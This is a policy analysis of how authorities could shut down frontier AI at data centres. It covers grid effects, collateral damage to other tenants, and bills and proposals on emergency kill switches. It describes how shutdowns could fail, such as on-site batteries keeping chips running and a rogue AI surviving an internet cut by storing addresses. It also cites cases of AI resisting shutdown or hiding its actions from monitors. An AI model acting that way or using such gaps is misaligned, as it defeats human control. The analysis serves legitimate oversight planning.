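### Gas plants and batteries at the campuses

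A campus that generates its own power takes less demand off the grid when it closes than one that the grid supplies. Colossus 2 used to rely heavily on gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* reports that in August 2026 its owner asked the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company, to supply it directly. On 29 November, Musk announced that SpaceX was connecting the site to TVA's 500,000-volt network, which would provide almost a gigawatt of additional power (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on 1 December that the connection was in use.

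The new connection makes an abrupt shutdown riskier for TVA's other customers. TVA is part of the Eastern Interconnection, so if the grid responded as it did in 2024, losing a gigawatt of demand would raise the frequency by only about 0.03 hertz. Local voltage is a bigger concern. Faisal puts Memphis's peak demand at about two gigawatts, so the site could be drawing half that much.

TVA can now cut off a large part of the site's power from outside, but the turbines and batteries could keep some of the computers running. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks, or container-sized batteries, in a satellite image taken in July. If these are the type that Tesla (2025) lists at 2 megawatts and 4 megawatt-hours per unit, together they could supply 1,440 megawatts and store 2,880 megawatt-hours. If they were fully charged and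 all connected to Colossus 2, they could run its computers for more than two hours after TVA cut the supply.

Colossus 1 has also drawn power from several sources. When its first phase was complete in May 2025, it had 150 megawatts from the grid and another 150 megawatts of batteries, and the temporary turbines that had powered it were being removed, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). In February 2026, TVA's board authorised up to 150 megawatts more for xAI, WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reported.

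The effect of shutting down Microsoft's new campus in Abilene will depend on how its 900-megawatt gas plant is connected. If the plant runs separately from the grid, a shutdown will not affect the grid. If it is connected to the grid and only the computers stop, the plant's surplus power could flow into the grid, with much the same effect as a loss of demand. The operator would have to reduce the plant's output as the computers stop. Some on-site plants are not allowed to send power to the grid, and NERC advises electricity companies to test the automatic systems that prevent it.

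### Tripping a site or ramping it down

An operator can trip a site by opening its breakers, which removes its demand at once, or ramp it down by stopping the computers in groups so that generators have time to adjust their output. Texas took an average of five minutes to recover from the sudden loss of a power station in 2025, and PJM took nine minutes to deal with the much larger loss in Virginia. A ramp of ten to thirty minutes should therefore avoid most of the disturbance from closing one campus. Taking hours mainly gives hospitals time to change their procedures and cloud customers time to move their work.

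| Method | What it requires | Effect on the grid | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip at once | Access to the breakers and control of all backup power | The full loss within seconds | May disturb neighbouring sites; unsaved work is lost |
| Ramp down over 10–30 minutes | A cooperative site operator, a tested sequence and contact with the grid operator | A series of small losses that generators can follow | Some of the AI keeps running for up to half an hour |
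| Ramp down over hours | The same, plus warnings to users and tenants | Little more than an ordinary change in demand | A dangerous AI, or its user, has hours to act |

At Abilene, the operator could switch off one of the eight buildings every four minutes and finish in about half an hour. Each building has roughly 103 megawatts of computers, so each step would raise the Texas grid's frequency by about 0.01 hertz, even in the first swing.

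Stopping the work in software may be as hard on the grid as cutting the power. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync, so their demand rises and falls together. In an August 2024 interview that Tesla quotes, Musk described power swings of 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second at the Memphis site. If an operator ended such a run with one command, most of its demand could disappear almost immediately, whereas separate jobs are easier to stop in stages.

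xAI promised something close to a 30-minute ramp when it came to Memphis. In November 2024, TVA's chief executive at the time, Jeff Lyash, told reporters that the company had agreed to install batteries and to show that it could reduce its demand within 30 minutes of a request from TVA (Hoptown Chronicle). A person familiar with xAI's thinking said that it planned to go further and cut its demand to nothing if the grid was under stress, according to Hardiman, in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI*. These arrangements were for the first Colossus site, and were meant to protect the grid at busy times. An official could use the same procedure to stop an AI, provided that the site did not simply switch to its batteries and carry on computing.

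Batteries could also let an operator stop the computers immediately without a sudden change on the grid. As the computers went off, the batteries would begin charging at the same rate, and then gradually draw less. For a site the size of Colossus 2 that took all its power from the grid, a steady half-hour ramp would require the batteries to absorb:

½ × 1,246 MW × 0.5 hours ≈ 312 MWh

That is about 11% of the Memphis batteries' estimated capacity. They would need that much free capacity and controls that react almost instantly. The operator would also have to keep the batteries from powering the computers again. No one appears to have tested a full shutdown this way, but it would let operators stop a dangerous AI quickly while protecting the grid.

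Without such batteries, the operator could first disconnect the site from outside networks, so that the AI can't reach other computers while the operator reduces power in stages. Disconnection would idle the chips that had been serving customers and lower their power use, so the operator might have to disconnect them in groups too.

Restarting needs similar care. If the authorities lifted an order and every building reconnected at once, generators would suddenly have to supply hundreds of megawatts more, and the grid's frequency would fall. After the 2024 accident, NERC recommended that grid operators agree in advance with large sites on how quickly they may reconnect.

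## Estimating how much damage separation avoids

A shutdown that spares the grid can still stop a lot of other people's work. Simple bookkeeping gives a rough idea of how much, and of how much less it would be if the AI had a site to itself. This is not an established method, and it needs only three quantities:

reach = target's capacity at the sites switched off ÷ target's capacity everywhere

bystander capacity = all capacity switched off − target's capacity at those sites

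saving from separation = 1 − (bystander capacity at the dedicated site ÷ bystander capacity at the shared site)

Suppose a developer could run 100 megawatts of AI on a campus where a neighbour uses 20 megawatts, or in a cloud building where other customers use 80. Closing the campus instead of the building would reduce the capacity that other users lose by 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The comparison is fair only if both closures stop the same amount of the developer's AI capacity. Otherwise, closing a small site would look harmless only because the site was small.

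The target can be a developer, a model or a single training run, and a narrower target leaves more bystanders on the same site.

H100e is the natural unit for reach because developers' totals are available in it. It does not work for bystanders in a cloud region, because Epoch AI counts only AI chips and a bank's servers would add nothing to the total. Megawatts of IT power cover both AI chips and ordinary servers, but they measure how much power the equipment could draw, not how much it is being used. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, so some of the capacity that a shutdown stops would have been idle anyway.

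### A campus with one user

Only OpenAI is known to use the 824 megawatts of computers at the Stargate campus in Abilene. If OpenAI is the target, the bystander capacity is 824 − 824 = 0 megawatts.

The reach is harder to calculate because the latest estimate of OpenAI's total capacity is a year old. Dividing Abilene's 1,019,000 H100e by the 1,743,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 gives 58%. This is far too high because three-quarters of Abilene's capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, came online during 2026, when OpenAI was also adding chips elsewhere.

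A better estimate accounts for that growth. Abilene has about a fifth of OpenAI's capacity if that capacity tripled during 2026, in line with the company's planned spending, and about 15% if it quadrupled, as Epoch AI estimates it did in both 2024 and 2025. Closing one of Abilene's eight buildings would stop roughly 2% of OpenAI's capacity, still without interrupting unrelated services.

The zero holds only if the order leaves out Microsoft's campus next door, which would add 672 megawatts of bystander capacity once it opens.

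### A campus with several AI users

Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of computers and 1,475,000 H100e, but SpaceX has not published how it divides them among its tenants. The table shows the effect of closing the whole site under three possible Anthropic shares, assuming for simplicity that SpaceXAI uses the rest.

| Anthropic's share of the site | Reach if Anthropic is the target | Bystander capacity | Reach if SpaceXAI is the target | Bystander capacity |
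|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 934 MW | 95% | 312 MW |
| 50% | 29% | 623 MW | 92% | 623 MW |
| 75% | 38% | 312 MW | 86% | 934 MW |

Anthropic's total here is Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, plus the later growth at New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and the assumed share of Colossus 2. It leaves out whatever else Anthropic added in 2026, so the true reach is smaller. SpaceXAI's total includes about 61,000 H100e outside the Colossus sites, on the assumption that this amount hasn't changed since a year ago.

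Closing Colossus 2 would stop around nine-tenths of SpaceXAI's capacity however the site is split between SpaceXAI and Anthropic, because SpaceXAI has so little capacity elsewhere. The split mainly affects how much of Anthropic's work would also stop, which varies threefold.

The 25% row fits the agreements that Anthropic and SpaceX made in May, but Anthropic has since rented much more. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports deals made between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX computing through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the computing, two and a half times the $1.25 billion agreed in May.

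At the price Google pays SpaceX, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 chips. With the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic probably already had at Colossus 2, that would be about 55% of the roughly 580,000 chips now at the site. This assumes SpaceX has delivered all the new chips and put them at Colossus 2, and neither company has confirmed either point. The middle row is therefore a tentative best guess.

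This best guess may soon be out of date. Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops, and calculates that the 90-day notice periods would let Anthropic leave both Colossus sites by the end of May.

Smaller tenants make the damage harder to estimate. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Reflection AI gained access to chips at Colossus 2 in June. Cursor also trained a model there, and SpaceX then announced that it was buying Cursor. Cursor's work would be part of the target if a shutdown order named SpaceX, but its loss would count as collateral damage if the order named only Grok.

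### A campus that mixes AI with ordinary cloud work

Data Center Richness cites an estimate that about half the capacity of Google's Columbus sites was for AI. Suppose a campus of ten 100-megawatt buildings has the same split, and all its AI capacity belongs to the target.

Closing the whole campus would stop 500 megawatts of AI and 500 megawatts of ordinary work. Closing it building by building could do much less damage, depending on which buildings the AI is in.

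| Where the AI is | Buildings to close to stop all of it | Bystander capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all ten buildings | 10 | 500 MW |
| Four AI-only buildings, plus half of two others | 6 | 100 MW |
| Five AI-only buildings | 5 | 0 |

In the second arrangement, closing only the four AI buildings would stop 80% of the AI without stopping any ordinary work. All the harm to bystanders comes from stopping the remaining 20%. An official might accept stopping only 80% if the aim was to slow a developer down, but not if a dangerous model could keep running on the rest.

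These figures are too low if the target shares the AI chips with other customers. If the cloud company rents half of the chips to those customers, closing five AI-only buildings would stop 250 megawatts of other customers' AI computing, and closing the whole campus would stop 750 megawatts of bystander capacity.

A separate campus with one user, like Abilene, would save 100% of the bystander capacity compared with closing this whole mixed campus, but nothing compared with closing five buildings that contain only the target's AI, because neither of those shutdowns would affect bystanders. An estimate that assumes the broadest possible shutdown of the shared site will therefore exaggerate the value of separation.

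For each megawatt of the target's capacity, closing a campus shared among AI developers can stop more bystander capacity than closing a mixed campus. If Anthropic is the target and has half of Colossus 2, closing the site stops one megawatt of bystander capacity for every megawatt of Anthropic's. Closing the whole mixed campus does the same, so the saving is zero. If Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is 75%, the saving is 67%. If its share is 25%, the saving is minus 200%, because the site then has three times as much bystander capacity per megawatt of Anthropic's as the mixed campus. However, the bystanders at Colossus 2 are other AI developers and their customers, and most people would rather lose access to a chatbot for a day than to their bank.

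### A cloud region with three zones

No cloud company publishes how much of a region's power each customer uses, so the numbers in this case are invented. A region has three zones of 100 megawatts each. A frontier model uses 20 megawatts in zone A, 10 in zone B and none in zone C. The halls that house it also contain 10 megawatts of other customers' AI chips.

Some bystanders can move their work when a site closes, which reduces the harm:

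capacity lost after failover = bystander capacity × (1 − share that moves successfully)

| What stops | Model's capacity stopped | Bystander capacity | Share that moves | Lost after failover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 30 MW | 270 MW | 10% | 243 MW |
| Zone A | 20 MW | 80 MW | 60% | 32 MW |
| AI halls in zones A and B | 30 MW | 10 MW | None | 10 MW |
| The model only, in software | 30 MW | 0 | – | 0 |

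More customers can keep running when a zone closes than when a region closes, because keeping a copy in another zone costs less than keeping one in another region. But moving 60% of zone A's bystanders takes 48 megawatts of spare capacity in the other two zones. If those zones had only 30 megawatts to spare between them, the loss would be 50 megawatts instead of 32, and their existing customers might have trouble too, as happened in London.

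The 60% and 10% are guesses. The closest thing to a measurement is in *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) by Parametrix, a company that monitors clouds and sells insurance against their failures. For 3 hours and 15 minutes of the October 2025 outage in Northern Virginia, customers had serious difficulty starting new machines in three of the region's six zones, but only minor trouble in the others. Businesses whose machines were already running or reserved suffered less than those that add machines as demand rises. A cautious estimate should therefore count a customer as able to move only if it already has working capacity somewhere else.

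Few customers pay to use more than one cloud. McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025), a teaching summary of press reports, mentions an Atlanta construction firm that was unharmed because it used several clouds, and describes this as insurance most businesses can't afford.

Even before accounting for failover, the damage avoided depends heavily on which shutdown the campus closure would replace. If the model moved to a campus shared equally with another developer, closing that campus would stop 30 megawatts of bystander capacity. That is 89% less than closing the cloud region would stop, but three times as much as closing only the region's AI halls.

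### From megawatts to money

The amount of capacity shut down is a poor measure of the harm. A training run on 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs about 210 megawatts. At the price Google pays SpaceX, leaving the chips idle would waste about $28 million a day, or $130,000 per megawatt. If a payment company's servers drew one megawatt, and a day without them cost shops $5 million in sales they never made up, shutting them down would do nearly 40 times as much financial damage per megawatt, not counting the harm to people who couldn't buy food or medicine.

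A better estimate would add up the losses service by service:

loss = loss per hour × hours stopped × (1 − share that moves successfully)

Nobody outside the cloud company has the list of services needed for this estimate, but insurers and risk analysts have estimated the total cost of some past outages. For the October 2025 outage, Parametrix put American companies' losses at $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, gave a preliminary range of $38 million to $581 million and expected losses near the lower end. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reported the likely figure as about $40 million.

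The estimates differ mainly because CyberCube estimated what insurers around the world would pay, which is much less than what customers lost. According to Parametrix, most cyber policies cover an interruption only after 8 to 12 hours, and the worst phase of this outage lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes. CyberCube also expected AWS to compensate some customers, and others not to bother filing claims. Parametrix has a commercial reason to stress uninsured losses because it sells policies that pay out sooner, but CyberCube's reasoning also implies that these losses were large.

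The estimate is much higher under a wider definition. Parametrix told Artemis, an insurance news service, that the outage might have cost technology and internet services worldwide billions in downtime and lost opportunities.

The losses were also very uneven. CyberCube estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations, over 2,000 of them large. Dividing Parametrix's total by that number gives only $7,000 to $9,000 per organisation, although the two firms were not counting the same organisations. Ponce Bank estimated that it lost $50,000 to $100,000 in a day, according to McGraw Hill. An average could therefore hide a few customers whose losses matter far more than the rest.

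For planning, a loss per hour is more useful than a total. Parametrix identified about ten hours of serious disruption, in two phases, while Coyer and Alafriz (2025), in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, give 15 hours for the whole outage. Dividing Parametrix's loss range by these durations gives $33 million to $64 million an hour. At that rate, a six-hour closure of a similar region would cost about $200 million to $390 million.

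That estimate could easily be too low for a deliberate shutdown. In October 2025, most machines already running kept running, and the worst phase came at night in the United States. Cutting the power at midday would stop every machine when people most needed them. The estimate is probably too high for most other regions, because Northern Virginia is AWS's largest region and supports services elsewhere.

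Losses do not grow in proportion to the length of a closure, so multiplying the hourly figure by 72 would not give a reliable estimate for three days. Some losses shrink with time, because shoppers come back later and companies rebuild their systems in another region. Others begin only after a while, such as when a firm misses its payroll. Insurers' losses would jump once the waiting periods in their policies had passed. The published estimates cover an outage of less than a day, so they are little help in estimating the losses from a week-long closure.

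Separation would also leave the losses of the AI's own users untouched:

share of all damage avoided = saving × bystanders' share of all damage

If separation prevented 90% of bystanders' losses, but bystanders bore only a third of the damage, it would avoid 30% of the total. AI users' share of the damage could be large. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at just under $17 billion, or $184 million a day. Customers presumably value Claude at more than they pay for it, but many could switch to another model or catch up the next day. A day without Claude might therefore cost its users from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The upper end would be comparable to American companies' losses in the AWS outage.

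### Stopping one training run or every copy of a model

A large training run is usually in one place, so closing a single site can stop all of it. If a run used 400 megawatts at Colossus 2, closing the site would stop the whole run, along with 846 megawatts of other work. SpaceX's staff could stop the run without affecting the other work by shutting down only the run's own machines, if they were willing and able to do so. If they were not, separation from cloud customers would make closing the whole site a tolerable fallback.

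Stopping every copy of a widely used model is much harder. The table shows how much each closure would add, using the same estimate of Anthropic's capacity as before, about 2.55 million H100e if it has half of Colossus 2.

| Closure | Share of Anthropic's capacity stopped | Bystander capacity |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 32% | None known |
| Colossus 1 | 11% | None known |
| Colossus 2 | 29% | 623 MW |
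| All other sites | 28% | Unknown |

The two campuses that only Anthropic uses account for 43% of its capacity, but closing them might not cut off any Claude users. Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's 2025 computing spending went to research and training. If that is still true, Anthropic could pause some of this work and use the chips to serve customers. Forlini describes software Anthropic built to divide its work among different suppliers' chips, which would make the switch easier. To remove a model from service, a shutdown has to cover nearly all of the capacity that could run it.

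Stopping the last part by closing sites would do the most damage. If the clouds' own platforms still account for about a tenth of Anthropic's capacity, as they did in 2025, they now run Claude on about 255,000 H100e. At Epoch AI's average for Anthropic's chips, those would need roughly 295 megawatts. If they were in regions like the invented one, with nine megawatts of other work for each megawatt of the model, closing the regions would also stop about 2,650 megawatts of bystander capacity, more than twice the size of Colossus 2.

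Withdrawing the model in software, or suspending a single account if the danger came from one customer's misuse, would have almost no effect on the regions' other customers. In shared regions, these controls limit the damage far more than any choice of which buildings to shut down.

A developer may not be able to stop every copy of its models by itself. Epoch AI notes that developers may lack operational control over the machines on which cloud companies run their models. If Epoch AI's high estimate for Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models is right, OpenAI could switch off every chip it rents and a fifth of the capacity devoted to its models would still be running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that cloud companies' copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together may have used up to about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An order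 to stop every copy therefore has to name the cloud companies as well as the developer.

Forlini reports that Anthropic plans to lease more dedicated data centres and expects them to provide a growing share of its computing. If they do, closing them would stop more of Claude without disrupting unrelated services, but Claude would remain in shared regions as long as customers wanted to buy it there.

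### The unknown that matters most

Abilene's estimated reach varies only from 15% to 20% depending on OpenAI's growth. The estimate of bystander capacity at Colossus 2 varies by a factor of three depending on how the site is split, which is unknown, and the estimated loss varies by a factor of two and a half depending on the failover assumed in zone A.

The estimate depends much more on whether a cloud company can stop the AI in a shared region without stopping anything else. In the three-zone region, shutting down the 30 megawatts of AI also stops 270 megawatts of other work if the whole region has to close, 10 megawatts if the AI halls can close separately, and none if software can stop the AI alone. The value of the ordinary services is also very uncertain, but it matters only if those services have to stop.

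## Proposals to keep frontier AI in separate sites, and the objections

If a cloud company cannot stop the AI in a shared region without stopping everything else there, an obvious remedy is to keep frontier AI out of shared regions. Two proposals come close to this for other reasons. One aims to keep cities from being hit if states attack each other's AI projects, and the other aims to make AI chips easier to find and control.

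### Far from cities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens to dominate them or to escape human control. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with spying and secret tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and end with missiles. The paper says missiles would probably be unnecessary, but it proposes that governments put large AI data centres in remote areas in case missiles are used, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos.

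In an ordinary shutdown, who uses a site matters more than how far it is from a city. Distance would protect a site's neighbours from an attack, but a data centre in the desert could still process a bank's payments, which a shutdown could interrupt. The Colossus sites, by contrast, are in Memphis but run little except AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states accept inspections, so that rivals can recognise data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services" and leave them alone. This is closer to what an official would need than their other recommendation, and it would work best if developers kept their most dangerous research off the chips that serve the public. Developers currently have good reason to move chips between the two uses, so an inspector's findings could be out of date within weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually inspect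 sites without revealing trade secrets, which could allow more frequent checks, but they describe the idea as speculative.

### In a few registered data centres

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 35 measures that could help governments halt dangerous AI work. One is to gather AI computing into a small number of secure, registered data centres, because authorities can't inspect or switch off chips they can't find. The researchers rate this measure's technological readiness as medium, meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice. They rate the readiness of periodic inspections as high, meaning no technical obstacle remains.

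Separate sites would help most in an emergency, while the AI is still confined to data centres. The researchers are unsure that anyone could stop an AI that had spread to personal computers. They suggest further study of options such as switching off parts of the electricity grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area.

Registering a data centre would give officials an address and an operator to call, but the site could still have banks and shops as tenants. Full separation would need a further rule against ordinary cloud work at sites that run frontier AI.

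The researchers also list inference-only chips, which could run a finished model but not train one efficiently. If developers served their customers from such chips, an official could close the training sites and leave most chatbots working. Some stages of training consist largely of running a model, so the division would be imperfect, but it would last longer than a company's promise to use one building for training and another for customers.

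### The alternatives once an AI has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) describes how destructive the remaining options could be. He assesses three measures that the United States might take quickly and on its own against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

The most violent way to shut down frontier AI is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. The AI might still survive, because a windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. The electricity grid would be more exposed, so people could lose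 power while some of the AI's chips still worked. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still very harmful, because industrial controls, payments, emergency services and traffic systems depend on it. One method would be to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. After about a day most lookups would fail, but an AI that had stored the numerical addresses could keep using them. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Either method would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

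The third measure is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer considers programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and others that would find and delete it. These would do less damage to infrastructure, but nobody has built them for this purpose, and they might also get out of control.

None of the three looks reliable to him. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, but says they would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets. This supports keeping frontier AI in known places, where a local shutdown has some chance of working. But no arrangement of sites can deal with copies of an AI, or effects of its actions, that are already elsewhere.

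### What California's SB 1047 would have required

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have made shutdown capability a legal requirement. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every version of it that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to state in its safety plan when it would do this.

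When shutting down a model, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of "disruptions to critical infrastructure". This would clearly have covered a power company that relied on the model. It was less relevant to a bank whose servers were in the next hall, because the developer would have been shutting down the model rather than the whole building.

Operators of large computing clusters had separate duties whenever a customer used enough computing power to train such a model. They had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. They also had to find out who the customer was and what the computing was for, and keep records for the state's Attorney General. The shutdown duty had no clause about critical infrastructure, which is a strange omission because operators are more likely than developers to control equipment that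 other tenants share.

Even so, the operator's duty might have limited collateral damage more than any siting rule. It applied to one customer's machines, so if SpaceX could do exactly what the bill required, it could have stopped Claude at Colossus 2 and left Grok running. Grok is SpaceX's own model, so it would have come under the developer's duty instead. However, an operator that could stop a customer's machines only by closing the whole building would still have stopped them, and the bill did not expressly forbid that.

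The duty would also have missed some of the places where precision matters most. The bill defined a computing cluster as machines on a fast shared network that could together perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1 to 2 × 10¹⁵, depending on the type of calculation, which gives:

10²⁰ ÷ (1 to 2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips

Abilene and both Colossus sites are far above that threshold. A few AI halls in an ordinary cloud region might be below it, even though shutting down the wrong part of that region could stop a hospital's systems.

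The bill's penalties for operators were small. A first violation would have cost up to $50,000, less than two minutes of the rent Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in May 2026. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, but the bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly.

### Laws and bills since 2025

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the shutdown duties. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill covers incident reports, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on AI oversight, transparency and accountability, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. No law in force in the United States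 or Britain appears to require separate sites for frontier AI or require developers to be able to shut it down.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create a federal shutdown duty. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if, for example, an AI had resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions from monitors, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill does not regulate where a model runs or who else uses the site. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

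The U.S. Senate bill to pause data-centre construction might even lead developers to put more AI chips in the same buildings as ordinary servers, since they would have more reason to use existing buildings if they could not build new campuses.

British proposals pay more attention to the data centre itself. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, tabled by August, that would allow ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems. Ministers could use them only in an emergency involving a catastrophic risk from an AI that had already helped to compromise important computer networks. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular drills. Anyone who failed to comply could go to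 prison for up to two years.

An earlier version in the UK House of Commons, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, placed these duties only on data-centre operators. The Lords version adds companies that deploy AI on a large scale. This is better for bystanders, because a minister could go to the company that can withdraw the model before asking anyone to close a building. But the test for an emergency covers only the danger from the AI, not the harm to the data centre's other customers.

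British shutdown powers would also apply only within Britain. A minister could close a data centre near London, but the developer could keep serving British customers from Sweden or Virginia. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* argues that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

### Would separate sites be easier to attack?

A country's frontier AI would be easier for an enemy to destroy if all of it were in a few known places. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point against a rival plan for the American government to build superintelligence in a desert compound. Satellites would easily spot the compound, and other countries might attack it before the project succeeded. Burying it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

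Deterrence by sabotage works only if every AI site remains vulnerable, so its proponents recommend that governments agree not to fortify their sites. A government that mainly wanted to keep its AI safe from attack would therefore find the plan unattractive.

Sharing a site with other businesses offers little protection, however. Drones struck shared AWS regions in the Gulf in March 2026, disrupting payment companies and a taxi app. Very large AI sites are visible from space whether or not they have other tenants. A government that hid its AI among banks' servers would in effect be using the banks as a shield, and the banks' customers would suffer if the enemy attacked anyway.

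The extra danger comes more from concentrating frontier AI in a few sites than from separating it from ordinary cloud services. A shutdown would spare ordinary cloud customers whether there were ten AI-only sites or one, and with ten, an attacker would have to hit them all. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, which probably means avoiding dependence on a few places. Gathering AI into a few registered data centres would work against that aim, although it would make an emergency shutdown easier. Registering a larger number of dedicated sites would be a reasonable compromise.

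### Is shared capacity too cheap to give up?

Sharing a site saves money when tenants are busy at different times. Suppose two companies each need 100 megawatts of computing at their busiest, but together never need more than 150. Separate sites would need 200 megawatts between them, so sharing would save a quarter of the capacity.

Most of that saving does not depend on sharing a building with ordinary cloud customers such as banks and shops. AI developers can share chips, or a single developer can serve customers by day and run experiments at night. A bank gains nothing from running its website on an idle AI chip, so AI and ordinary cloud work mainly share land, power connections and staff.

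Separation is more expensive in smaller markets. A hospital or bank may be legally required to use a model that runs in its own country, where demand might fill two AI halls but not a campus. An ordinary cloud region with AI halls that staff can switch off separately would make more sense there.

### Would officials order shutdowns too readily?

Gruetzemacher's argument that officials will act sooner if they expect less harm also has an uncomfortable side, because they may act on weaker evidence. A simple rule shows how much weaker. If a shutdown would remove the danger completely, it is worth ordering when:

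probability that the danger is real > cost of the shutdown ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose the harm would be $10 billion. If closing a cloud region costs $300 million, the official should act when the probability of harm is above 3%. If closing a separate campus costs $30 million, the threshold falls to 0.3%. The official would then order more shutdowns on false alarms, and would be right to if $30 million was the true cost. But an official might count the banks that stayed open and overlook the AI's own users, whose losses are less visible.

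Governments can already shut down too much through software, so separate sites would not create that power. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone without closing a building, and would have had the same effect if Claude had been on its own campus. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the order as export controls.

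Legal safeguards are therefore a better answer than making shutdowns more painful. The House bill would require each order to be proportionate and the Secretary to report it to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the request would fail if there was no reply. The order would stay in force during this time, so a company that used the full 48 hours could be offline for a week before getting an answer. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

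The bill gives these rights of appeal only to the company under the order, not to another developer on the same campus or a bank in the same cloud region, even if the shutdown costs them more than it costs the company. The British amendment would require ministers to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days. Under the Commons version, the High Court could change the order and award compensation, but only an operator or provider could apply. Letting other tenants apply would be a simple improvement to either proposal.

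Agreeing on a plan in advance could prevent both hasty and late shutdowns. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants had to advise the American president during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and they asked for a detailed response plan before any real crisis. Without such a plan, an official with a convenient way to shut down a site could easily shut down the wrong one.

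### Is the industry separating or mixing?

Since 2025, AI chips have increasingly been housed apart from ordinary servers, but AI companies have increasingly shared sites with each other. For example, New Carlisle, Anthropic's one well-documented campus at the end of 2025, had about 40% of the company's estimated capacity. By the end of 2026, New Carlisle and the two Colossus sites together may have about 72%. The true share is probably lower, because the estimate leaves out some capacity that Anthropic added elsewhere in 2026. The share at campuses where Anthropic is the only known user rose only from 40% to 43%. Most of the apparent increase comes from Colossus 2, which Anthropic shares with competitors.

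The move to AI-only sites is largely due to the cooling and wiring that dense AI racks need, which are easier to build into a new campus than to add to old data halls. Developers may also find it easier to protect a model from theft at a site with fewer outsiders. Neither reason requires a campus to have only one tenant.

Campus owners have a financial incentive to mix their own work with that of tenants. At the average price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in May 2026, an owner that left 100,000 chips idle for a month would give up about $380 million in rent. An owner whose model needs fewer chips than expected will look for tenants, as SpaceX did.

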